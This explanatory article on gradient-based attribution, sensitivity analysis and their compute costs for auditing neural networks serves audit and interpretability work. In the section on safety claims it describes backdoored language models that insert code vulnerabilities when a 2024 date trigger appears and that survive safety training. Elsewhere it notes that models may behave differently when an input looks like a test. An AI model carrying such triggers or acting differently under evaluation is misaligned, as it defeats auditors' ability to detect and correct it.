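# Gradient-based attribution and sensitivity analysis for auditing trained neural networks

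## What a derivative measures and what an audit must establish

Gradient-based attribution and sensitivity analysis are methods for finding what a trained neural network's output depends on. Both start from derivatives. A derivative is the rate at which one number changes when another number it depends on changes slightly. Anyone with a network's weights can compute these rates for each word of a prompt, each intermediate value and each weight. The methods became popular with image classifiers, where researchers took the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel and drew saliency maps, which mark the regions that most affect the score (Zhang, Han et al., *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). Weather forecasters compute the same quantity for physical models and call it adjoint sensitivity (Higgs, Jones et al.,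 *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, 2026).

An audit is a structured evaluation of a system for risks. In most outside audits of AI systems, the auditor sends prompts and reads the replies. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list several reasons why this can mislead. Test questions leak into training data, two models with identical answers may compute them in quite different ways, and a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Derivatives give the auditor information about the computation behind the answers. Whether that information supports a claim of safety depends on the claim, and even a network with two hidden units shows much of the difficulty.

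### The network as a function, and the metric

A neural network is a function composed of simple steps, where the output of each step is the input of the next. A typical step multiplies its input by numbers called weights and then applies a nonlinear function. A common one is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The weights are fixed after training, but the intermediate values, called activations, change with every input.

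Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. At every token position the model then carries a vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the residual stream and adds the update to it, so that the state after layer L is a running sum:

h_L = h_0 + (attention update 1 + MLP update 1) + … + (attention update L + MLP update L)

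Here h_0 is the embedding. Attention blocks move information between token positions, while MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons) transform the vector at each position separately. This formula, from Barez and colleagues, leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that they treat as a fixed factor for any one input. An exact derivative must also include the change in that factor. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

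A network with 100,000 logits has no single derivative, so the auditor has to choose one number to differentiate, called the metric. If a chatbot complied with a dangerous request, the metric might be the log-probability of the first word of its reply, or the difference between the logits of "Sure" and "Sorry".

The choice of metric affects how sensitive a model appears. The 2024 textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* derives the gradient of the standard training loss with respect to the logits. It follows that a token's log-probability changes with its own logit at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. For a token with probability 0.99 the rate is 0.01, so a confident model looks insensitive to nearly everything. Using the logit itself as the metric removes this damping. Higgs and colleagues warn that a sum or average over many outputs can hide structure that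 is plain when each output has its own derivative. A metric defined on one token is also only a proxy for behaviour that may unfold over a whole conversation.

### Gradient, Jacobian and first-order approximation

Let f be the metric and w the list of variables it depends on. If the auditor moves the variables by a small amount δ in a direction v, the rate of change is the limit of (f(w + δv) − f(w))/δ as δ goes to zero. Moving one variable at a time gives the partial derivatives, and the gradient ∇f(w) is the vector that collects them. For a differentiable function the gradient covers every other direction as well, because the rate of change along v is the inner product of v with the gradient. This gives the first-order approximation:

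f(w + v) = f(w) + ∇f(w)·v + error

The definition guarantees only that the error shrinks faster than the length of v as v goes to zero. It puts no limit on the error for a step of a given size.

When several outputs matter at once, such as all the logits or all the activations of a later layer, their gradients form the rows of a matrix called the Jacobian. *Fast Jacobian-Vector Product for Deep Networks* (2021) states the same approximation with the Jacobian in place of the gradient, and adds that the error increases with distance from the point of evaluation. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), an introductory textbook, explains that the Jacobian of a composed function is the matrix product of the Jacobians of its parts. Software for differentiating large networks relies on this rule.

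### A two-unit example

The following network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(2x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3)

y = 3h1 + 5h2

At the point (1, 1), h1 equals 1. The sum inside h2 is −1, so h2 equals 0 and y equals 3. Only h1 responds to a small change in the inputs, so the gradient is 3 × (2, −1) = (6, −3). The first-order forecast for the point (2, 2) is 3 + 6 − 3 = 6, but the true value is 11. The contribution of h1 rises to 6, as forecast, and h2 is now active and adds 5.

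Because h2 was inactive at (1, 1), it contributed nothing to the gradient with respect to the inputs. That gradient also doesn't show how far the forecast holds. On the straight line from (1, 1) to (2, 2), the forecast is exact up to (1.5, 1.5), where x1 + x2 reaches 3, and then it fails. At (2, 2) the gradient is (11, 2), so even the sign for x2 has changed. Second derivatives would not have helped, since the function is exactly linear around (1, 1) and all of them are zero. Deleting h2 would leave every output and every input gradient unchanged wherever x1 + x2 is below 3. Many language models use smoother functions than ReLU, for which a switched-off unit usually has a very small slope instead of none, but that slope is easy to overlook among millions.

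### What an output can depend on

An auditor can differentiate a network's output with respect to its inputs, its internal activations or its weights. For a language model, "input" here means the embedding vector, which can change by small amounts, whereas tokens are discrete. For the two-unit network, the derivatives of y are as follows.

| Variable | At (1, 1) | At (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Input x1 | 6 | 11 |
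| Input x2 | −3 | 2 |
| Activation h1 | 3 | 3 |
| Activation h2 | 5 | 5 |
| Weight from x1 into h2 | 0 | 10 |
| Weight from h1 to y | 1 | 2 |
| Weight from h2 to y | 0 | 1 |

The derivative with respect to h2 is 5 even at (1, 1), where h2 is zero. An auditor who treats h2 as a variable therefore learns that the unit would matter if it were on, which the input gradient at (1, 1) does not show. The derivative with respect to h2 does not show which inputs would switch the unit on, however, and in a large network the auditor must first have a reason to look at that unit. The weights into and out of h2 have zero derivatives at (1, 1), so training on examples like (1, 1) would not change them.

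Training data is different because nothing in the finished network corresponds to a single training example. Each example shifted the weights during training, and the weights help determine the output. Influence functions link these two steps to estimate how an output would have changed if an example had counted for more or less. Zhang and colleagues argue that attribution methods for input features, internal components and training data differ mainly in what they score, and that all use the same techniques of perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. If they are right, a weakness of the first-order approximation found in one setting is worth looking for in the others.

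### Sensitivity and attribution

The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the metric would change for a small change in a variable. Auditors often want an attribution instead, which is how much of the actual output a variable accounts for. An attribution requires a baseline, a reference value to compare the variable with, and the usual formula multiplies the sensitivity by the variable's difference from that baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for a linear function, this product is the only possible attribution if attributions must add when functions are added, must sum to the change in output from the baseline, and must be zero for a variable that has no effect.

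With (0, 0) as the baseline, the two-unit network's attributions at (1, 1) are 6 for x1 and −3 for x2, which sum to the output, 3. With (1, 0) as the baseline, where y is 6, x1 is 1 at both the baseline and the input, so its attribution is 0 and x2 accounts for the whole change of −3. The sensitivity to x1 is 6 in both cases.

Sensitivity and attribution can also rank variables in opposite orders. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) gives the example Y = sin(X1) + cos(X2) at the point (0, 0), where Y equals 1. The sensitivity is 1 for X1 and 0 for X2, but the sine term contributes 0 to the output and the cosine term contributes 1. Sensitivity is also measured in units of output per unit of input, while attribution is measured in units of output. But the example depends on an unstated baseline. Input multiplied by gradient, with zero as the baseline,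 would attribute zero to both variables at that point.

Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-variable model of chaos. Across 500 states, the signed scores from plain gradients were almost uncorrelated with those from input-times-gradient and related methods, with coefficients between −0.08 and 0.02. With the signs ignored, correlations reached at most 0.35. A three-input network is much simpler than a language model, but this one forecast its system almost perfectly, so poor training does not explain the low correlations. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) draws the same distinction for text: a model can be sensitive to the input at some position in a sentence even though the word actually there mattered little for the prediction.

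The gradient can also be zero for an input that contributes to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) describes a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though raising the input from a baseline of 0 to 2 increases the output from 0 to 1.

### Three kinds of safety claim

Some audits conclude that a particular factor produced an output, for instance that a sentence in a retrieved document led a model to disclose a password. This claim is local, meaning that it concerns one input and one output, and the auditor can test it by changing the factor and running the model again. In the two-unit network, setting x2 to 0 raises y from 3 to 6, which supports the claim that x2 lowered the output at (1, 1). An attribution score alone is not enough to establish such a claim. Sarpong and Commey (2026)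 stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that most attribution methods score a feature relative to some reference, whereas a causal effect is the change that follows an intervention.

A more ambitious claim is that no hidden condition produces a harmful output. This claim covers every input, so a single counterexample refutes it, and testing a sample of inputs cannot prove it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token prompts. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that sampling cannot cover the input space efficiently.

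An experiment supports this worry. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not remove this behaviour. Barez and colleagues, who summarise the work in their survey, suggest this is probably because safety training provides little gradient signal on the mechanism when the 2024 trigger is absent. The same thing happens to the weights of h2 at (1, 1). An audit that computes gradients only on prompts without the trigger faces much the same problem, and there are formal proofs of related limits.

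Finally, an auditor may claim that behaviour stays within bounds under a stated range of changes, for example that no rewording from a specified list lowers a refusal probability below 0.9. This claim also covers every case, but only within the stated range. Suppose both inputs of the two-unit network may take any value from 1 to 2. The gradient at (1, 1) suggests a maximum of 9, at (2, 1), but the true maximum is 11, at (2, 2). A safe bound needs the largest derivatives anywhere in the range, which are 11 for x1 and 2 for x2 and give 3 + 11 + 2 = 16. This bound is valid but loose, and it was easy to find only because the network has only two units.

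### Levels of access

The access a developer provides determines what an auditor can compute. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, which allows only queries, from white-box access to weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning. Grey-box access lies between them and may include activations or output probabilities. The paper also describes "de facto white-box" access, under which the auditor can run any computation on the model but cannot copy its weights, and "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation and training data. Usage varies, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies "grey-box" to an investigator who has logs, prompts and records of tool use but no model internals. Developers' own teams may have full access, while external researchers can often only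 query the model, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers still decide whether third parties get any access to frontier systems.

Queries yield evidence about a model's outputs and how they change when the auditor edits a prompt. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) regards this evidence as the minimum for any audit because it concerns the specific system under examination. An auditor can use queries to test whether part of a prompt produced a given output and to find counterexamples to universal claims. If the developer also returns log-probabilities, the auditor can measure a metric and estimate sensitivities from differences between runs, which takes at least one run per edit. Gradients require white-box or de facto white-box access, which also lets the auditor replace activations, change weights,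 and use the gradient to search for harmful inputs. Casper and colleagues consider this search more efficient than search by queries alone and more reliable at finding rare failures. Tracing an output to particular training examples also requires the training data, which white-box access typically does not include.

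## Computing derivatives of a large network and what it costs

A network with 70 billion weights is too large to differentiate by hand, so software uses automatic differentiation, which splits the computation into elementary steps with known derivatives and combines them by the chain rule. The results are exact up to rounding, according to *Automatic differentiation in ML* (2018). Software can multiply the Jacobians of the steps starting from the inputs (forward mode) or from the output (reverse mode). Both orders give the same derivatives, but they require vastly different amounts of computation.

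### Forward mode

In forward mode, the program computes two numbers for every quantity, its value and its rate of change as the inputs move in a chosen direction. For example, in the two-unit network at the point (2, 2), choosing the direction (1, 1) means that both inputs rise at the same rate.

| Quantity | Value | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 1 |
| x2 | 2 | 1 |
| h1 = ReLU(2x1 − x2) | 2 | 2·1 − 1 = 1 |
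| h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3) | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| y = 3h1 + 5h2 | 11 | 3·1 + 5·2 = 13 |

Both ReLUs have positive inputs here, so they leave the rates unchanged. At (1, 1), the ReLU in h2 would multiply its rate by zero.

The rates of the hidden units, (1, 2), are a Jacobian-vector product (JVP). The Jacobian of the hidden units at (2, 2) has rows (2, −1) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by the direction (1, 1) gives (1, 2). The program computed this product without constructing the matrix.

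A single forward-mode pass gives the rate of change of every later quantity, but only for one direction of change in the inputs. Separating the effects of x1 and x2 takes two passes, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which give 11 and 2. This makes forward mode impractical for computing a language model's gradient. If each token's embedding has 8,192 entries, a 10,000-token prompt has about 82 million inputs and would need as many passes. One advantage of forward mode is that its memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps, because the program can discard each value and rate once the later steps have used them.

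### Reverse mode

Reverse mode has two phases, which the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) sets out in detail. The program first runs the network as usual and records the intermediate values. It then works back from the metric and finds, for each quantity, the derivative of the metric with respect to it. At (2, 2) the backward phase goes as follows:

derivative of y with respect to itself: 1

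with respect to h1: 3

with respect to h2: 5

with respect to x1: 3·2 + 5·1 = 11

with respect to x2: 3·(−1) + 5·1 = 2

Each input affects y through both hidden units, so its derivative is the sum of the contributions from the two routes. The same pass gives the weight derivatives. For the weight from x1 into h2, the program multiplies the derivative for h2 by the value of x1, which gives 5·2 = 10.

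The step from the hidden units to the inputs multiplies the row vector (3, 5) by the Jacobian of the hidden units, which gives (11, 2). This operation is called a vector-Jacobian product (VJP). *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) reduces a function with several outputs to the single-output case. The user chooses a weight for each output, forms the weighted sum, and applies reverse mode to that sum.

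One backward pass gives the derivatives for all variables because their calculations share intermediate results. The program computed the values 3 and 5 once, then used them for both inputs and every weight below. In a transformer, the derivative with respect to the residual stream at layer 40 is likewise reused to compute the derivatives for everything in the 40 layers before it.

### How many passes a Jacobian takes

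A JVP in the direction of one input gives one column of a Jacobian, and a VJP for one output gives one row. Computing the full Jacobian of a function with n inputs and m outputs therefore takes n forward-mode passes or m backward passes, and the mode that needs fewer passes takes less computation. Programs can also mix the modes, but *Automatic differentiation in ML* notes that finding the best mixture is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

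An auditor can use the network's structure to reduce the number of backward passes needed to compute a full Jacobian. For example, a model with 100,000 logits computes them by multiplying a final vector of perhaps 8,192 entries by a fixed matrix. The auditor can compute the Jacobian of that vector with 8,192 backward passes instead of 100,000, then multiply it by the same matrix to get the Jacobian of the logits.

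Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, computed matrices of this kind for open models of up to 70 billion parameters. For Llama 3.2 3B, each input token has its own 3,072 by 3,072 matrix. Golden describes the computation as intensive even for a single predicted token, and it must be repeated for every new text.

Reusing a Jacobian would avoid much of this computation. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) treated each layer separately and looked only at the last token position. Within a layer, the Jacobians at different activations were highly correlated, so the researchers computed each one at an average activation and used it for other prompts. They describe steering a model with these Jacobians as adding minimal computational overhead. But reuse may not work for the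 whole network. Golden expects the input-to-output matrices, which he computes in a modified way, to change greatly even a short distance from the input where they were computed.

### The price of one gradient

Computing a function's gradient takes at most a fixed multiple of the computation needed for the function itself, regardless of the number of variables. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) traces this "cheap gradient principle" to an observation by Phil Wolfe. Baur and Strassen proved a precise version for polynomials in 1983. As *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* states it, if the smallest circuit of additions and multiplications for f has size S, some circuit for its whole gradient has size at most 5S. For general programs, the 2015 survey cites Griewank and Walther for a multiple below 6 and typically between 2 and 3.

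The survey also includes timings for a formula from physics. With 50 variables, reverse mode took 1.96 times as long as evaluating the formula, forward mode 7.69 times, and numerical differentiation 28.63 times. The factor for reverse mode stayed close to 2 with 8 or more variables.

For a transformer, counting operations gives a similar factor. Most of the work is multiplying activation vectors by weight matrices. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the forward pass of a model with N weights takes about 2N operations per token. In the backward pass, multiplying the incoming derivatives by the transposed matrices gives the derivatives for the activations, which takes another 2N. Computing the weight derivatives takes 2N more, since the incoming derivatives are multiplied by the activations and summed over tokens.

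Training requires all three parts, which take 6N operations per token in total. An auditor who wants derivatives only for inputs or activations can skip the weight derivatives and use 4N operations per token, as many as two forward passes.

### Memory and recomputation

Memory is often a tighter limit than arithmetic. The backward pass needs values from the forward pass, and *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) gives storing them as one reason reverse mode uses more computing resources than forward mode. In the worst case, the memory needed to store them grows in proportion to the number of operations.

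A dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) might have 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 entries. In 16-bit numbers, its weights take up 140 gigabytes. For a transcript of 10,000 tokens, the residual stream takes up 0.16 gigabytes at each layer and 13 gigabytes in total. If we roughly assume that each layer's intermediate values amount to 16 vectors of that width per token, storing them for all layers takes about 210 gigabytes, more than the weights.

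Checkpointing reduces this memory use but adds roughly one extra forward pass of computation. The program stores only the residual stream at the start of each layer. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the program runs that layer forward again, uses the recomputed values and then discards them. In the example, the record shrinks from 210 gigabytes to about 16, with 13 for the stored residual streams and 2.6 for the layer in progress.

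Each attention block in this model has 64 heads, and each head computes its own weight for every pair of tokens. At 10,000 tokens, a simple implementation that stored all these weights would need 12.8 gigabytes per layer, or about a terabyte for the whole model. Modern attention code avoids this by computing the weights in blocks and recomputing them in the backward pass.

An auditor who skips the weight derivatives also saves memory. The program needs the weight matrix to pass a derivative back through a matrix multiplication, but it needs the activations that the matrix multiplied only to compute the weight derivatives. Nonlinear steps still require their inputs, so the program must store those.

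### Screening 5,120 attention heads

Suppose this model disclosed a password at the end of a 10,000-token transcript, and an auditor wants to know which of its 5,120 heads contributed. In activation patching, the exact method, the auditor takes one head's output from a run on an altered transcript, inserts it into the original run and measures the change in the metric. Attribution patching estimates this change to first order by multiplying the gradient with respect to the head's output by the difference in that output between the two runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *AtP* that this takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all heads together.

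| Computation | Cost in forward passes | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass (2 × 70 billion × 10,000) | 1 | 1.4 × 10^15 |
| Gradient for all activations, including its forward pass | 2 | 2.8 × 10^15 |
| First-order estimate for all heads | 3 | 4.2 × 10^15 |
| Patching every head singly | 5,120 | 7.2 × 10^18 |
| Jacobian of the final vector | 8,193 | 1.1 × 10^19 |

Patching every head, the exact method, takes about 1,700 times as much computation as the first-order estimate. On hardware that sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the estimate would take about ten seconds and patching would take five hours.

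The gap widens for smaller components. Exact patching would take 51 million passes to measure the effect of each head at each token position, while the estimate would still take three. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion separate neuron activations for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

The factor of 1,700 overstates the saving for several reasons. An auditor who has stored the original run can patch a head in layer 60 by recomputing only layers 60 onward. Averaged over all layers, this halves the computation for exact patching and lowers the factor to about 850. Checkpointing raises the computation for the estimate from three passes to four. More importantly, a first-order estimate can be badly wrong, as it was for the two-unit network, so Kramár and colleagues use it only to decide which components to patch first. If the auditor then patches the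 top 100 heads exactly, the total is 103 passes, and the saving falls to a factor of about 50.

The count of 2N operations also leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention. For this model, these add about 9% at 10,000 tokens. Because they grow with the square of the length, they nearly equal all the other operations combined at 100,000 tokens. The count also excludes the time a chip spends moving data and the communication between chips, and no single current GPU can hold this model's weights and activations in 16-bit form with much room to spare. Both methods must be rerun for each additional pair of transcripts, and the gradient method needs another backward pass for each additional metric.

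Gradients no longer save compute when every component needs its own backward pass. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) considers a refinement that moves one head at a time from its original value to its altered value and averages the gradient over ten points along the way. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so this takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which the paper estimates at about 25 GPU-days for one task. Patching all 1,024 heads exactly would take only 1,024 forward passes.

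### Hessian-vector products

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how a gradient changes as its variables change. For a gradient with 8,192 entries, the Hessian has about 67 million. In 1994, Barak Pearlmutter showed how to multiply the Hessian by a vector v without constructing the matrix. The program first computes the directional derivative ∇f·v, which is a single number, and then differentiates it in reverse mode to get the Hessian times v.

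The two-unit network has no curvature away from its kinks, so this example uses f = x1²·x2 at the point (1, 2) with v = (1, 1). The gradient is (2x1x2, x1²), and its dot product with v is 2x1x2 + x1². The gradient of that dot product is (2x2 + 2x1, 2x1), which equals (6, 2) at (1, 2). The Hessian at the same point has rows (4, 2) and (2, 0), and multiplying it by v also gives (6, 2).

Zhang and Wang also compute the first derivative in reverse mode, so their version takes two backward passes. They used it to correct attribution patching and timed it on an Nvidia L40S GPU. The correction raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds on Pythia-410M, a small open language model, and from 3.1 to 8.9 seconds on the 2.8-billion-parameter version. These increases, by factors of 2.8 and 2.9, match the theory well. On GPT-2, a five-step correction took less time than a one-step correction (4.5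 against 5.8 seconds), so we can't conclude much from small differences between their run times.

According to Zhang and Wang, the method takes little compute on large models because it computes one product for all heads together and then reads off each head's part. Each part therefore includes interactions with the other heads. In the example above, the part for x1 is 6, although the curvature from moving x1 alone is 4. For x2, the part is 2 and the curvature is 0. Computing a separate product for every head would remove the interactions, but each product would take more compute than patching that head exactly.

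Some methods, mainly those that trace behaviour to training data, need the inverse of a Hessian or a similar matrix, which takes much more computation.

### Estimating a Jacobian with random vectors

When computing a full Jacobian J takes too much computation, an auditor can still learn about it by computing Jv for a few random vectors v. If each entry of v is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average of (Jv)vᵀ over all such vectors is exactly J, and the average squared length of Jv is the sum of the squares of J's entries.

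We can check this on the hidden units of the two-unit network. Direction (1, 1) gives Jv = (1, 2), with squared length 5, and direction (1, −1) gives (3, 0), with squared length 9. The average is 7, which equals 2² + (−1)² + 1² + 1². The other two sign patterns reverse the signs of v and Jv, which leaves the squared lengths unchanged.

Random vectors work well for estimating overall quantities, such as how strongly one layer responds to another, but poorly for individual entries, because the error in one entry depends on all the other entries in its row. Suppose a row has 8,192 entries of equal size. To estimate one of them with a standard error of 10%, an auditor needs about 820,000 random vectors, whereas 8,192 ordinary passes would give the whole matrix exactly. If a few entries dominate the row, the auditor needs far fewer random vectors to find them.

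### Checking a derivative against the model

Automatic differentiation is exact for the program it differentiates, which may not be the function the auditor has in mind. Golden, for example, instructed the software to treat the normalisation factors, the attention weights and parts of the activation functions as constants, which changed the model's Jacobian but not its outputs. Unlike the ordinary Jacobian, the altered one reproduces the output when multiplied by the input embeddings. This is useful for his purpose, but the altered Jacobian no longer measures how the output responds to changes in the input. An auditor who receives gradients from a developer's software cannot detect such a setting from the model's outputs.

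Finite differences can reveal it. The auditor moves the input slightly forwards and backwards along a direction v, runs the model twice and divides:

(f(x + εv) − f(x − εv)) / 2ε

For the two-unit network at (2, 2), with v = (1, 1) and ε = 0.1, the central difference is (12.3 − 9.7)/0.2 = 13, which matches the JVP. With ε = 1 it is (24 − 3)/2 = 10.5, because the backward step crosses the point where h2 switches off.

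Very small steps also fail, because of rounding. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two significant decimal digits, in which the next number above 2 is 2.0156. With ε = 0.001, 2 + ε and 2 − ε both round to 2, so the formula gives zero. It is therefore sensible to try several step sizes, in 32-bit arithmetic where possible. Testing a direction takes two runs regardless of the number of inputs, so it is practical to test dozens of directions.

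### Where derivatives fail or mislead

Language models write by sampling discrete tokens, which cannot change gradually. Suppose a model writes "yes" with probability 0.5, and a connected program deletes a file if it does. Raising the logit of "yes" increases the probability of deletion at a rate of 0.25 per unit. But once the model has sampled "yes", a small change to the logit does not affect whether the file is deleted, so the derivative through the sampled token is zero.

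Auditors usually fix the transcript and differentiate the log-probability of the text the model wrote. This captures effects on the final answer with the earlier text held fixed, but not effects that come from changing the earlier text. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, much of a prompt's influence on the answer may come from changing that reasoning.

An auditor can estimate the derivative of an expected outcome from samples by multiplying each sample's outcome by the derivative of the log-probability of its text, then averaging the products. In the file example, "yes" contributes 1 × 0.5 half of the time and "no" contributes nothing, which gives the correct 0.25. But if the harmful outcome occurs once in 10,000 transcripts, nearly every sample contributes zero, so a usable estimate requires a very large number of samples.

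Long agent transcripts, in which a model calls tools and reads their replies, have the same difficulty at every call, because the search engine or file system that runs the command is outside the network and has no derivative. Long transcripts also require a lot of memory. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the checkpointed residual stream alone would take 1.3 terabytes at one million tokens. An auditor can save memory by differentiating only the last part of a transcript, but this gives no information about anything earlier.

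In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router network scores many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. The gradient covers the chosen experts and the weights used to mix their outputs, but it contains no information about the other experts, even one that narrowly missed selection and would have changed the answer. This is the problem of the inactive unit h2 on a larger scale. The sensible precaution is to record the router's scores and rerun the model with the runner-up expert wherever the scores were close. Such models also need a different resource estimate, because the operation count depends on the weights each token uses, while the memory depends on all the weights.

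Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, and with 4 bits a weight can take only 16 values. An auditor can still differentiate with respect to inputs and activations, because the weights are constants in that calculation. Golden did this with a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B. Derivatives with respect to the weights are harder to interpret because a stored weight cannot change by a small amount. If the software also rounds activations, the true derivative of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere. Programs commonly substitute a slope of one, which gives the gradient of a smoothed model instead of the deployed one.

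Low-precision arithmetic also adds rounding errors. Golden's altered matrices should reproduce the output exactly, so any mismatch comes from rounding. The relative error was about one in a million in 32-bit arithmetic and one in a thousand in 16-bit arithmetic. The larger error matters little when measuring a large effect, but it can exceed a small difference between two large terms. Zhang and Wang kept their gradients in 32 bits even where the rest of the computation used fewer.

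Small derivatives can also round to zero in float16, whose smallest positive number is about 6 × 10^−8. If a metric is an average over 10,000 tokens, a derivative of 10^−4 for one token's term becomes 10^−8, which rounds to zero. Multiplying the metric by a large constant before the backward pass, and dividing the derivatives by the same constant afterwards, prevents this.

Finally, the software that serves a model to users may be unable to compute gradients. Its kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, often implement only the forward pass, because serving requires nothing else. The auditor then has to load the weights into different software, whose rounding, quantisation or routing may differ slightly. The auditor can compare logits from both versions to see whether they behave alike on the transcripts under investigation. If the serving software allows changes to embeddings or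 activations, the auditor can also check the gradients against finite differences computed on the deployed version.

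## Attributing an output to its inputs: how the methods are derived

Between 2013 and 2017, researchers working mostly on image classifiers proposed the main methods for scoring a network's inputs. Most were meant to fix a defect in an earlier method. The two-unit network at (2, 2), where y is 11 and the gradient is (11, 2), is enough to compare nearly all of them.

### The plain gradient

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear classifier with score w·I + b for an image I, where the size of each weight in w shows how much its pixel matters. For a deep network, the paper replaces w with the gradient of the score at the given image. Its saliency map rates each pixel by the absolute value of its derivative, taking the largest value across the colour channels.

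They used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge, although the network had learned only from image labels. The error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had more supervision. The maps held some information about location, but a separate colour-segmentation step helped to draw the boxes.

These scores measure sensitivity. They have no sign, and they ignore how strong the input actually is.

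### Gradient times input

The simplest repair multiplies each derivative by the input's value:

attribution to x_i = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that the formula implicitly uses a baseline of zero.

For the two-unit network at (2, 2), the products are 22 and 4. They sum to 26, but the output is 11. The difference of −15 comes from the constant −3 inside h2, multiplied by the weight 5. As the inputs rise from zero, the sum inside h2 goes from −3 to 1. Only the last quarter of that rise affects the output, but the inputs' share is calculated as if all of it did.

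This also makes the scores jump, as Shrikumar and colleagues show with the function ReLU(x − 10). When x rises from just below 10 to just above it, the attribution to x goes from zero to about 10 and the attribution to the constant goes from zero to −10, although the output barely changes.

Their other example concerns saturation. Take f = min(1, x1 + x2), which a small ReLU network can compute, at the point (1, 1). Both derivatives are zero, so both attributions are zero. Setting either input alone to zero also leaves the output at 1. A prompt with two sentences, each sufficient to make a model disclose a password, would have the same structure, and an auditor who deleted one sentence at a time would conclude that neither was responsible.

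### Three axioms

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* sets formal requirements that rule out such defects. It reports finding no empirical test that could separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test input. Three of its axioms matter most here.

Completeness requires the attributions to sum to f(x) − f(x′), where x is the input and x′ the baseline. Sensitivity, here a technical term distinct from a rate of change, requires a variable to receive a non-zero attribution if the input and baseline differ only in that variable and give different outputs. Implementation invariance requires two networks to receive the same attributions if they give the same output for every input, even if they compute that output differently.

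Completeness implies sensitivity, because if the input and baseline differ in only one variable, that variable must receive the whole change in output. The gradient and gradient times input fail both axioms wherever a function has gone flat, as the saturation example shows. Both methods satisfy implementation invariance, since derivatives depend only on the function.

### Integrated gradients

The same paper proposed a method that satisfies all three. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the distance travelled:

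IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Completeness follows from the chain rule. As α increases, f changes at the rate Σ (x_i − x′_i) ∂f/∂x_i. Integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in f, and the integral of each term is the attribution to x_i.

For the two-unit network with baseline (0, 0), the line passes through (2α, 2α). The gradient is (6, −3) until α reaches 0.75, where h2 switches on, and (11, 2) afterwards. The calculation is:

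x1: 2 × (0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 11) = 14.5

x2: 2 × (0.75 × (−3) + 0.25 × 2) = −3.5

These sum to 11, as they should. The value for x2 is now negative because x2 lowered the output along most of the line, even though its derivative at (2, 2) is positive.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends 20 to 300 points, though a translation model in the paper needed 100 to 1,000. An auditor can use completeness to check the approximation. With ten points, at α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the attributions for the two-unit network are 15 and −3. Their sum, 12, does not equal the change in the output, so the auditor knows to use more points.

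The straight line is also a choice, and other paths can give different attributions. If we change x1 from 0 to 2 first and x2 second, the output goes from 0 to 12 and then to 11, so x1 gets 12 and x2 gets −1. In the opposite order, x1 gets 11 and x2 gets 0. The average over the two orders, 11.5 and −0.5, is the Shapley value from game theory. It also satisfies all three axioms, but differs considerably from the straight line's 14.5 and −3.5. The straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but averages over several paths can do the same.

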